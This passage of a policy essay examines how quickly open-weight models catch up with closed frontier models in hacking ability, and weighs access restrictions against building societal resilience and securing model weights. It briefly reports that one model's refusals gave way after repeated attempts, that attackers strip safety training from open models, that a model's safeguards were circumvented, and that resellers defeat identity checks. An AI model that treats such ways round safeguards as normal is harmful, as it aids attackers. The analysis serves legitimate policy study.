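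The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, studied this lag in July 2026 in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* The study covers two Chinese models, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro. AISI picked each as a candidate for the best open-weight hacking model at the time of its release. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged that GLM-5.2 probably led the open-weight models in hacking when it came out, though it was well below the strongest closed models.

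AISI gave each model 70 short tasks in areas such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code) and cryptography. The easiest 18 needed a technical background but little knowledge of security. The hardest eight were for people with ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

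The models also had to attack a simulated corporate network called "The Last Ones", which contains about 20 machines in four sections. A complete attack takes 32 steps, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs of up to 100 million tokens, and AISI compared the average number of steps each model completed.

| Open-weight model | Test | Comparable closed model | Lag |
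|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex (February 2026) | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | Simulated network | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | Just under 7 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | 70 short tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro (April 2026) | Simulated network | None; below Claude Sonnet 4.5 (September 2025) | 7 months or more |

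AISI summarises the lag as four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its internal tests of open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The seven-month figure is for GLM-5.2, the better of the two models. V4-Pro did worse on the network than a seven-month-old model that was already behind the frontier in hacking when it was released.

AISI treats the network result as weaker evidence, because it has fewer simulated networks than short tasks. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It may have lacked the hacking skill for the next step or been unable to sustain a long plan, and the test can't distinguish the two. The network also had no active defenders, so finishing it would be easier than breaking into a well-protected company. But AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open-weight models, and a determined attacker might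 do better with them. V4-Pro sometimes refused a task, but it complied after a few repeated attempts.

The open-weight models were also cheaper to run. At the developers' advertised prices, a 100-million-token run on the network cost about $85 with either Claude Opus model, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 runs with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra runs help if an attack fails by bad luck, but not much if the model never gets past a certain step. A fairer comparison uses short tasks that Opus 4.5 and V4-Pro both always solved, which cost $12.50 per task with Opus 4.5 and $0.28 with V4-Pro. These costs are estimates, because AISI ran the open-weight models through other companies.

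AISI found that the gap in hacking narrowed, while on general measures the gap grew a little after early 2025. Both could be true, since a company can catch up in hacking and still fall behind in other skills. But the hacking result depends on a couple of models and on earlier tests that AISI did not publish, so it is too early to extrapolate from it.

A second measure gives a similar estimate. Epoch AI built a hacking version of its index from about fifteen benchmarks, most of which test whether a model can construct exploits. By October 2026 the best open-weight model was GLM-5.3, which researchers later used to attack the Firefox browser in a controlled test. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give GLM-5.3's score as 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162). Barry's estimate of six to seven months is based on this comparison. Some of the scores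 come from only a few tests, and a difference of two or three points could easily be noise.

GLM-5.3 had not yet matched Claude Mythos Preview, which came out in April and scores 165. Epoch AI estimates that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking. If open-weight models had kept improving at their earlier pace, they would have taken about seven months longer than usual to reach its level. AISI had warned in July that it could not predict from its results whether open-weight models would reproduce this jump.

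They seem to have done so without much extra delay. In December 2026, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* compared Moonshot's model with Claude Mythos 5, which represented the closed frontier in June, on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. The two performed about equally, and neither finished the hardest network. Moonshot published the weights in November, so the lag was about five months, and AISI concludes that the gap has broadly held. Constantin reported that Moonshot said it had cut hacking data from the model, which makes the result more striking.

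For hacking, the best current estimate of the lag *l* in the earlier inequality is four to seven months. If a defence takes a year to build, someone would have to start building it five to eight months before the first closed model with the relevant ability came out. A cautious planner would assume eight, because starting three months too early usually does little harm.

### From servers to home computers

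The largest open-weight models don't fit on an ordinary computer, so most people who use them rent servers or pay a hosting company. This usually leaves a business that could notice misuse or refuse a customer. People no longer need such a business once a model small enough for a home computer is equally capable.

In the newest general estimate of this second stage, from August 2025, Epoch AI found that a single top-of-the-line gaming card could run models that matched the frontier of six to 12 months earlier. The card, Nvidia's RTX 5090, cost under $2,500. The estimate draws on four measures, including a test of graduate-level science questions and a ranking by users' votes. Epoch AI adds that the lag in real use may be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to tune them for particular benchmarks.

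A rough check using newer scores gives a lag of about a year. Qwen 3.6 35B-A3B, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Alibaba released in April 2026, has 35 billion parameters. At four bits per parameter, a common form of compression, it takes up about 17.5 gigabytes, so it fits in the gaming card's 32 gigabytes of memory. It scores 145 on Epoch AI's general index. The first closed model to score higher was OpenAI's o3, released almost exactly a year earlier. Qwen's score is uncertain by about three points either way, and compression may lower it slightly, so the lag could be some months longer or shorter.

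In the same month, the much larger Kimi K2.6 was five months behind the frontier. By these figures, general abilities took about five months to get from the best closed models to open-weight models that need a server, and about seven more to reach models that run on a home computer. Nobody seems to have measured this second delay for hacking in particular. It may well be longer, because attacking a whole network requires a model to work through a very large number of tokens, and small models tend to be weaker at long tasks.

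A measure that depends on hosting companies, such as checking the identity of customers who rent powerful servers, could therefore remain useful for some months after a model's weights become public. It would do little against a criminal group or government that has its own servers.

### What a lag does not measure

A lag ends on the first day someone could download a comparable model. It doesn't measure who downloads the model, how much skill they need to use it, or what they do with it.

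Harm may come some time after a capability reaches open-weight models, because a criminal group still has to set the model up, find suitable targets and work out how to make money from them. It may also come sooner, because attackers can misuse closed models and many attacks need much less than frontier ability. For example, an older model can be enough to attack an organisation that hasn't installed last year's security updates.

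Events in 2026 show how hard it is to connect the dates. Frontier capabilities jumped in April with the release of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A wave of disclosures of critical software vulnerabilities, known as "Black October", came about six months later, in late October. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, describes it as the point at which the cyber risks of AI models began to materialise. Moonshot did not publish the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which AISI found comparable to Mythos 5, until November.

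Disclosures are also an ambiguous sign of harm, because a vulnerability becomes public when an attacker exploits it or when a defender finds it and asks the software's maker to fix it. Lambert sees reports of strained security teams as a sign that the system is working, because more people and money are going into fixes.

These figures also don't measure how quickly defenders adopt new capabilities. Once the weights of a capable model are public, a hospital can run it on its own machines and search its software for flaws without sending any data to an AI company. The hospital might do so that month or three years later, depending on its staff, its budget, and whether anyone there has time to fix the flaws the model finds.

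## Restricting access, buying time or building resilience

Recent estimates suggest that open-weight models gain a new hacking ability four to seven months after closed models do. People who accept that figure disagree about how to use the time. Some want to keep dangerous models away from terrorists and criminals permanently. Others want to delay access long enough to prepare, and a few think holding models back mostly hurts the people who defend computer systems.

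### Keeping dangerous models from terrorists

The fullest plan for lasting restrictions is in *Superintelligence Strategy*, a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang of the training-data company Scale AI. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, Hendrycks (2025) explains why the paper treats terrorists separately from powerful states. States can deter each other from reckless AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. Terrorists don't respond reliably to threats, so governments have to keep the technology from them, as they try to do with fissile material and the ingredients of chemical weapons.

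*Compute security* means knowing where high-end AI chips are and stopping smugglers. Governments would keep records of who owns the chips, inspect data centres, install tamper-evident cameras and check that owners had scrapped their obsolete chips. *Information security* means protecting the weights of dangerous models from theft. Hendrycks would concentrate on keeping out terrorists and disloyal employees, because keeping out a superpower is far harder and, he thinks, much less important. *Safeguards* are measures a developer applies to its own service, such as filters that block dangerous requests and identity checks that let virologists make requests that are blocked for anonymous users.

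Hendrycks and his co-authors expect any of these measures to fail sometimes, so they rely on several layers. They suggest checking whether the plan is working, for example by counting the high-end chips whose location is unknown or the attempts it takes to get past a model's safeguards. They would rather make developers liable for serious misuse than license them, because best practice can change every year and most government agencies lack the expertise to keep up.

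Published weights are the obvious weakness in restricting access, because a group that downloads a model doesn't have to steal it or get past the developer's filters. The paper calls it irresponsible to publish the weights of a model capable of creating weapons of mass destruction, but a rule against publication works only if every country with a capable developer enforces it. Hendrycks argues that rival powers have a common interest in control. Just as the United States is safer if Russia knows where its fissile material is, each power benefits when the other keeps track of its chips. A common interest seems plausible for biological weapons, which could harm any country. It is less convincing for hacking, since governments hack each other and the companies that publish the strongest open-weight models gain users by publishing them.

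### Toner's case for buying time

Helen Toner, of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology in Washington, wrote her essay partly in reply to that paper. She accepts most of its diagnosis, agreeing that advanced AI could make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new pathogen, that some people will try, and that society can't yet reliably stop them. But she rejects the conclusion that only strict nonproliferation can manage the danger.

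Her main reason depends on the difference between two kinds of policy target. A *frontier target* is whichever models are most advanced at the time. A government that wants to know how close developers are to human-level AI can watch the largest and most expensive training runs, of which there will only ever be a few. A *fixed-capability target* is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the American power grid. As that level gets cheaper to reach, a government trying to restrict it has to watch more people. Terrorist misuse is a fixed-capability problem because an attacker needs only a good enough model, even if better ones exist.

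Toner illustrates this with a thought experiment. Suppose advances in nuclear technology kept reducing how much uranium a small bomb required and how highly enriched it had to be. At first, inspectors could track large stocks of uranium and the plants that enrich it. Eventually they would have to scrutinise anyone with a big enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains tiny amounts of uranium. Inspections would become more invasive over time while catching a smaller share of potential bomb-makers.

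Toner says that something that took a world-class computing cluster can often run on a high-end gaming chip only a couple of years later, and newer scores suggest about one year for general abilities. Nuclear technology hasn't developed this way, and Toner doubts the comparison between it and AI. *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) also argues against the comparison, on the grounds that it inflates expectations and distracts from practical rules for particular sectors.

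Toner also criticises opponents of nonproliferation who stop at this point, because showing that restrictions would be oppressive and ineffective does nothing about the attacks. She proposes instead using the *adaptation buffer*, her term for the time between a clear forecast that a dangerous capability is coming and the day it becomes widely available. During that time, governments could teach infrastructure operators what to expect and help them change their practices. Security companies could build the newest AI abilities into widely used defensive software before attackers get them, and officials could plan how the economy would recover from a major attack. She offers these as sketches and says she is not an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity.

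Limited restrictions, such as keeping new frontier models private for some months or years, can lengthen the buffer by postponing its end. Better forecasting can lengthen it by bringing forward its start. Toner's example of a useful forecast is an uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. When OpenAI reported in 2025 that its models were close to helping novices create known biological threats, she concluded that the buffer for that ability had already begun.

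Suppose an ability reaches open-weight models five months after the first closed model has it, and testers predict it six months before that closed model appears. The buffer is then 11 months. Persuading developers to hold back open weights for another three months would extend it to 14 months, and so would predicting the ability three months earlier. The earlier forecast doesn't restrict anyone's access to a model, but it helps only if somebody acts on it.

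The buffer in Toner's plan may be too short for the work. Slow projects depend on forecasts, which can miss sudden jumps in capability. Epoch AI estimates that Claude Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend in hacking, so a planner who had relied on that trend would have had about seven months less than expected to prepare.

Toner concedes much of this. She writes that she doesn't "particularly like our chances" if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic and geopolitical turmoil. Even a single threat could cause enormous damage if infrastructure operators were very slow to change, or if a new technique suddenly made models that are already public much better at hacking. She still thinks it is better to make the most of whatever time there is than to concentrate on restricting access.

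She also limits the argument to misuse. Societies have long adapted to tools that give bad actors more power, but they have never lived with machines more capable than people. She is therefore much less confident that adaptation would help if AI systems themselves tried to take control. The argument also doesn't count against restrictions aimed at the frontier. Export controls can't stop someone from putting eight chips in a basement, but they may limit who can build a cluster of several hundred thousand.

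The two works disagree less than their titles suggest. Toner finds that many advocates of nonproliferation, when she presses them, want to delay open releases by a year or two to give defenders time, which is close to her own view. In a September 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin, she said that the most advanced systems should stay closed at least initially, so that people can study new risks. The remaining dispute is over whether to plan for the restrictions to end. A government that expects them to fail within a year or two has a reason to spend heavily on defences now, while one that expects them to last may delay that spending.

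### A framework for adapting

Toner's list of defensive projects is informal. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had already offered a systematic way to look for such projects. They define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI while taking as given which capabilities exist and how far they have spread. They compare this to climate policy, where some measures cut emissions and others, such as flood defences, reduce the damage from warming that still occurs.

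Bernardi and colleagues divide the path to harm into five stages. Someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it dangerously, the use causes an initial harm, and that harm leads to a wider impact. Safeguards, release decisions and export controls act on the first two stages. Adaptation acts on the other three, through measures they call avoidance, defence and remedy. The table shows these measures for two of their examples, an AI-written message that tricks a particular employee into giving away access, and a terrorist attack on critical infrastructure.

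| Measure | What it reduces | Deceptive message to an employee | Attack on infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Dangerous use | Make staff names and contact details harder to find | International agreements to track and prosecute attackers |
| Defence | Initial harm | Train staff, and require a colleague's approval to open sensitive files | Use AI to find and patch flaws, and share information about attacks |
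| Remedy | Wider impact | Keep false documents among the real ones, so that a thief can't trust them | Backup power for hospitals, and drills for restarting the grid |

These measures, such as backup generators in hospitals, work regardless of who trained the attacker's model or how many other people have it. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more computation than GPT-3, which was a frontier model four years earlier. A regulator would have struggled to supervise all of those organisations.

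Adaptation doesn't usually happen by itself. Pedestrian deaths in Britain fell partly because of speed limits and safety campaigns, not only because people took more care. Bernardi and colleagues therefore describe a cycle in which society identifies a risk, chooses a response, carries it out and measures whether it worked. They define *resilience* as the capacity to keep repeating this cycle. For example, two American research agencies funded work to harden infrastructure because they expected the spread of AI that could find software flaws.

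The obvious objection is that adaptation may be too slow. Bernardi and colleagues themselves point out that it took decades to act against smoking after people widely understood the harm. AI may create new problems faster than institutions can deal with the old ones, and some of the damage could be permanent. Part of their answer is to slow the spread a little through staged release, in which a developer gives a model to a few users first and widens access gradually, so that everyone else has time to adapt. In practice, their position is close to Toner's, with temporary restrictions supporting lasting defences.

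The framework helps people find options but doesn't show which would work. Bernardi and colleagues make no claims about the merits of their examples, and the entries in the table differ widely in cost and difficulty. A company can train its staff in a week, whereas an international agreement on prosecuting hackers might take a decade and still leave out the countries that shelter them.

Goemans and colleagues add that resilience has to cover changes that rules for new models miss, such as improvements made after a model's release. AISI has started a programme to study how people use AI, partly to spot risks such as financial instability caused by autonomous trading or purchasing. Knowing where AI is spreading helps a government decide which defences to pay for first.

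### Resilience without extraordinary powers

Toner and Bernardi would use some restrictions to support adaptation. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more worried about how restrictions affect government. They were replying to the journalist Derek Thompson, who argued that AI is dangerous and unpredictable enough to justify "extraordinary" regulation, including bans on selling some products.

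Kapoor and Narayanan consider a measure more extraordinary if it acts on predicted rather than demonstrated harm, if it restricts people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and if it bypasses normal lawmaking, for example by emergency declaration. Voluntary testing before release ranks low on this scale, and they call export controls on chips modest. Licensing every release or banning open weights would rank much higher. The American order against Anthropic's models in June 2026, which came after their essay, had all three features.

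The first argument is that nonproliferation is brittle. Nuclear controls work to some extent because weapons require enriched uranium, which is hard to get. AI requires no equivalent material, and the basic training methods are well known. If one breakthrough made training much cheaper, a country that relied on restrictions would suddenly be exposed, with few other defences.

Kapoor and Narayanan also expect restrictions to escalate. To keep a given capability out of reach, a government has to control open-weight models, then access to closed ones, and perhaps eventually what researchers publish and where they work. Kapoor and Narayanan ask supporters of restrictions to say in advance where they would stop. New technologies will raise the same questions after AI, so the powers officials gain now could become permanent.

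Encryption is their main precedent. The US government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed a guaranteed way for officials to read private messages, and opened a criminal investigation into a programmer who had released such software. Court rulings and executive action undid most of this, and encryption became the basis of online banking and shopping. The precedent supports their worry about overreach, but it shows that a democracy can reverse restrictions. Their other example is less reassuring, because Americans broadly accepted it when the government expanded the FBI's surveillance after a wave of terrorist attacks with dynamite.

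Kapoor and Narayanan want governments to pay for defences across society instead of imposing restrictions. Schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses would get AI-assisted testing of their systems, and rewards for reporting flaws would cover much more than technology companies' products. They point out that security has already adapted to tools with superhuman abilities. Fuzzers, which feed software huge numbers of strange inputs until something breaks, find flaws on a scale no person could match. Anyone can download them, but they became mainly a defensive tool, partly because defenders have better access to the systems they test.

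The comparison with fuzzers works better for finding flaws than for exploiting them. A fuzzer usually reports a crash, which a highly skilled person must still turn into an attack. Models that can build exploits unaided remove much of the need for that skill. Kapoor and Narayanan do accept that earlier transitions were painful, and that teenagers once brought down leading websites.

A more serious objection is that the American government may be unable to do what Kapoor and Narayanan recommend. The president can restrict a few companies with one order, but building resilience requires Congress to provide money, agencies to cooperate and thousands of local organisations to act on good advice. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge this and say it is why governments find restrictions tempting. They reply that the work is unavoidable, because restrictions will fail anyway and the failure will do more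 damage if nobody has prepared. This is a good argument for starting, but it doesn't show that governments can finish within a few months. A short restriction could still be worthwhile if officials used it to start the work.

CyberScoop's *Why blocking AI models won’t stop the cyber threats they create* (2026) similarly argues that AI companies can find flaws and write patches, but only the government can build a long-term defence. Lawfare also recommends that officials set up a standard process specifically for evaluating open models, so that they don't have to improvise each time a strong one appears.

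### Saxe's case against restriction

Kapoor and Narayanan concede that limiting access might help in the short run, but the security researcher Joshua Saxe thinks it makes cybersecurity worse. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy … makes us way less safe* (2026), he notes that attackers and defenders can use the same models. An attacker can search a program for flaws, but its developer can search it first and fix what it finds before release. He therefore thinks safety depends on who adopts the models, how they use them and how quickly.

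Saxe expects defenders to gain more from AI than attackers, because there are many more of them, they have far more computing power, and they control the software and networks under attack. He argues that they also have more to gain and a strong reason to try something new, because they are losing and a skilled, well-funded team can already break into almost any organisation with traditional methods. As evidence, he notes that AI capable of writing deceptive messages has been available for several years without transforming crime.

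Saxe argues that restrictions on closed models mainly affect defenders. Serious attackers avoid those models anyway, because developers monitor their customers and can cut them off. An attacker can instead take an open-weight model that is a few months behind, remove its safety training and train it further on hacking. Saxe would give the public wide access to the best closed models, with monitoring and a quick response to abuse. He wants defenders to use them to fix the neglected problems behind most break-ins, such as old software with known flaws, accounts with too many privileges and logins that require only a password.

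He also wants American companies to publish the weights of stronger models, and accepts that this would help some attackers. He worries more that Chinese models could end up running commands on most servers in democratic countries. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (April 2026), Lambert likewise warned that broad restrictions on open models could leave cybersecurity less prepared.

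The case is weakest on unskilled attackers. An elite team may gain little from AI because it can already break into systems, but Toner is concerned about novices who can't. If a model lets thousands of novices do what only a few teams could do before, it matters less that the best teams have hardly improved. Saxe's evidence about deceptive messages doesn't settle this, because writing a convincing email has always been easier than writing an exploit.

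Defenders' greater resources may also help them less than he suggests. *Tipping the Scales* (2025) notes that defenders have to protect a vast number of possible entry points, while an attacker needs to succeed only once. Older automated security tools took little computation, so a defender could run them everywhere, but the strongest AI abilities increasingly require long and expensive runs. A criminal group can spend its whole budget on one promising target, while a hospital has to check every system it owns.

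Saxe would reply that attackers get comparable models within months whatever developers do, so withholding the best ones only delays defenders. This argument is persuasive once a comparable open-weight model exists. Before then, a developer can give a model only to defenders, which may help them more than a general release would. Whether that works depends on how many defenders get access. If the developer admits 50 large companies and no hospitals, the restriction still delays the hospitals.

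### Where the predictions differ

These views lead to different expectations about how long restrictions can delay the spread of a dangerous ability. Hendrycks thinks rival governments could cooperate well enough to keep such abilities from terrorists over the long term. Kapoor and Narayanan expect a delay of a few months at most. Saxe doubts the United States and China could cooperate closely enough to stop the spread, because they have failed to cooperate closely on Taiwan, Iran and climate change.

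For hacking, the lags that AISI measured support the shorter estimates. In June 2026 the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of English-speaking countries, told organisations to prepare for faster and more sophisticated attacks. In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) infers that the agencies no longer believe they can confine powerful hacking abilities to well-meaning users. Hendrycks's position would look stronger if the leading Chinese developers started withholding models with a particular dangerous ability, and kept doing so after rivals had released one.

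The second disagreement is about whether defenders adopt new models faster than attackers. Saxe predicts that defenders will if they have access. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Cyber Apocalypse Now*, he argued that AI had favoured defenders so far by helping them fix bugs en masse and monitor networks better. He also expected attackers to improve, with governments turning open-weight models into very powerful cyber weapons.

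Both sides could be right, but about different defenders. A large software company has engineers, money and control over its own code, and may well fix flaws before attackers find them. A small hospital depends on other companies' software and may install the fixes months late. The time that dangerous flaws remain unfixed on the machines people use is therefore a much better measure of whether defenders are ahead of attackers than the number of flaws AI finds. It also matters whether early access shortens that time outside the technology industry.

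The views also differ on whether temporary restrictions become permanent. Toner's plan assumes that governments can delay a release and later allow it, while Kapoor and Narayanan expect the controls to grow as capabilities advance. The events of June 2026 partly support both views. According to the Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*, the White House imposed export controls after Amazon reported a way around the safeguards of Fable, another Anthropic model. The controls covered all foreign nationals, and complying was so complicated that Anthropic withdrew both Fable and Mythos completely. American defenders therefore lost access too, though the order lasted less than a month.

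Lawfare cites an Axios source close to the administration who said leading AI companies or their allies lobby for a ban on open-weight models every three to five months. This is one anonymous account, and companies that sell closed models have a commercial reason to want such a ban.

Once anyone can download a comparable open-weight model, keeping the closed one from the public protects very few people, and a government that meant the restriction to be temporary should lift it. Officials might instead try to ban the open-weight model, as Kapoor and Narayanan predicted. Legislators could reduce that risk by writing an expiry date into the original restriction and requiring a new vote to extend it.

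## Security standards that stop a lead being lost early

Restricting access to a model achieves little if somebody copies the model first. A lead can end early if someone steals the weights, training methods leak, a competitor trains on the model's answers, or resellers sell access to people the developer has excluded. Each shortens a follower's wait by a different amount and requires a different defence.

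### Stolen weights

Anyone who steals a model's weights gets all its abilities at once. *Securing AI Model Weights*, published in 2024 by the American research institute RAND, explains that the weights combine the results of the computation, data and research that went into training. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running such a model cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief also has to know the model's architecture, but that is a much smaller secret, and the weights may reveal it.

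Open-weight models currently take four to seven months to match the hacking abilities of frontier models, so someone who stole a frontier model's weights on release day would get those abilities that much sooner. A theft before release would put the thief even further ahead. If the thief posted the weights online, everyone would have the abilities early, not just the thief's group.

According to RAND, at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked irreversibly by early 2024. RAND cites the leaks of a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in January 2024. Public cases probably understate the problem. Many national-security experts told RAND that the vast majority of well-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

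A large model file takes longer to steal if hardware limits the total rate at which data can leave the storage system. Copying a one-terabyte model would take 116 days at 100 kilobytes a second, or 28 hours at ten megabytes a second. RAND's experts disagreed sharply about these limits. Some thought they would prevent theft while barely hindering legitimate use, and others thought they would hinder legitimate use without preventing theft.

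### Leaked training methods

A company can secure a file more easily than an idea. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes techniques that could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. Someone who learns a training method still needs chips, data and engineers to build a model with it, but the method can improve every model they train afterwards. The paper's example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings of answers to train a model to give more useful ones. Anyone who had obtained this method before it was published could have used it to improve several generations of models.

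The wait-time formula gives a rough estimate of how much time a leak saves a follower. If training costs fall threefold a year anyway, stealing a method that halves them saves a follower with a constant budget seven to eight months. The follower saves less if it would soon have found the method on its own, and some methods give an advantage for only a few weeks.

Leaks can also help people who could never train a large model. Better prompting and fine-tuning techniques cost little to apply, so a small group could use a leaked one to get better performance from an open-weight model it had already downloaded.

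The main defence is to divide up the information so that few people know a whole method and few computers store one. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define five levels of protection. The lowest two are ordinary good practice, and the third adds programmes to detect disloyal employees. The top two could require shielded rooms, government-style vetting, and limits on where researchers travel and whom they talk to.

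### Distillation through paid access

A follower can distill a leading model without a break-in, by buying the answers it trains on. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese developers of conducting more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek.

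DeepSeek asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind finished answers to get examples for training a reasoning model. It also had Claude grade answers against a set of criteria, and such grades can serve as the reward in reinforcement learning. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A follower can therefore start copying a new model almost as soon as it is released.

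Other American developers reported similar activity. According to Just Security, OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek employees had found ways around OpenAI's access restrictions, and Google documented attempts to extract Gemini's abilities. *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Anthropic accused Alibaba of what Anthropic called the largest known attack of this kind. When TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared in February, none of the three companies originally accused had responded publicly.

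In September the American security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI made the strongest accusation so far. Their joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), names six companies and calls distillation the core of their development strategy. It says Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

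The advisory says distillation makes development "significantly shorter" but gives no number of months. It also says DeepSeek copied GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 between late 2024 and mid-2025, but both models came out after that. It describes billions of tokens of copied output, whereas developers pretrain large models on trillions. Distillation therefore probably replaces part of the expensive work done after pretraining, and the follower still has to pay for the rest. Anthropic says copying at this scale requires advanced chips. It also uses the attacks to argue for export controls on those chips, so it has an interest in attributing its rivals' progress to copying.

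Distillation may transfer some abilities better than others. Moonshot's Kimi K3 was much weaker in hacking than expected from its general scores, possibly because closed models that refuse to write exploits give followers few examples to learn from. Any such protection was brief, since Moonshot's next model roughly matched Claude Mythos 5 in hacking.

To detect distillation, the agencies recommend looking for new accounts that immediately use their maximum allowance and for subscriptions with implausibly heavy use. They want developers to share what they find, because a campaign spread over several companies may look harmless to each one. They also suggest subtly altering the answers given to suspected distillers to make them less useful for training. This could harm an honest customer flagged by mistake, who might never find out.

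### Resold accounts

Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, but resellers do. *Inside the Black Market for America's Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026) describes a Beijing office building where about six tenants sell access to American models. They advertise openly, take payment in yuan and forward each request through an account registered abroad. *80,000 relay servers help users in China* (Markovic, 2026) reports that at least 10,800 relay servers hide users' identities this way.

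A buyer can use the newest model without waiting for an open-weight equivalent, but the developer still runs the model and can refuse requests or close the account. Buyers also can't be sure which model they are using. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90 percent off*, researchers in Germany audited 17 resale services and found that many substituted other models. One model sold as Gemini 2.5 scored 37% on a medical test, compared with nearly 84% for the real model.

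Identity checks make reselling model access harder but don't stop it. ChinaTalk's *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* describes a supply chain that includes merchants who register accounts in bulk, services that provide foreign phone numbers, and engineers who study Anthropic's software for ways around its checks. Tom's Hardware reports that when Anthropic began asking some users for photo identification and a live selfie, the resellers recruited people in poorer countries to complete the checks in person.

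Resale also makes distillation harder to detect. Anthropic found one network running more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixing distillation with requests from unrelated customers. A follower can even buy recorded conversations from a third party without contacting the developer, which Martindale (2026), in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*, considers harder to stop than direct distillation. Dagher (2026), in *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, describes a related trade in which American firms sell training data to Chinese developers. Dagher thinks the US government could stop those sales under existing law, and Feldman thinks the government also has the means to pursue the resellers.

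### RAND's five security levels

RAND's 2024 report gave developers and governments a common scale of security levels for protecting model weights. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it. The report drew on interviews with 32 experts and listed 38 ways of stealing weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff.

| Level | Attackers it should probably stop | Some of the measures it adds |
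|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks aimed at nobody in particular | Multifactor authentication, regular software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and disloyal employees | Access only through software that makes copying difficult, approval by several people, two independent layers of defence |
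| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state hackers | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage with no connection to outside networks except for production use, eight independent layers |

Extra effort against one kind of attack doesn't make up for neglecting another. For example, excellent network security won't protect a company that has left a spare copy of the weights on a poorly guarded machine.

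The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about the top of the scale. Some thought SL3 would stop anyone, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder the best state hackers. RAND concluded that SL5 was not yet possible and a company would probably need help from national-security agencies to reach it.

### What developers and governments have done

By 2024 several developers had published policies committing them to stronger security for more dangerous models, but RAND noted that these policies did not yet contain concrete plans for achieving it. In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under a stricter standard, which included early limits on outgoing bandwidth. Anthropic intended the standard to stop criminal groups but not the most capable states. California's SB 53, passed later that year, requires large frontier developers to publish how they protect unreleased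 weights, but it doesn't set a minimum level of protection.

Outsiders can't easily tell how well these companies protect their models. *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, points out that developers don't publicly state which RAND security level they have reached, and that researchers' laptops sometimes still hold model weights. A company that allows weights on laptops falls short of SL2.

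*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft by a non-profit task force, is the most detailed plan for the top level. Security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, though not all contributors necessarily endorse it. The draft assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. It builds on the US standards agency NIST's catalogue of security controls, which many high-security organisations already use.

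Under the draft, a company would keep its most sensitive models in *weight enclaves*, isolated parts of a network that has no outside connections. Each enclave would have to fit inside a single facility. Only approved, signed code could run there, and any large transfer would have to travel on encrypted physical media. These restrictions could make it impossible to train one model across several distant data centres, a problem the draft does not resolve.

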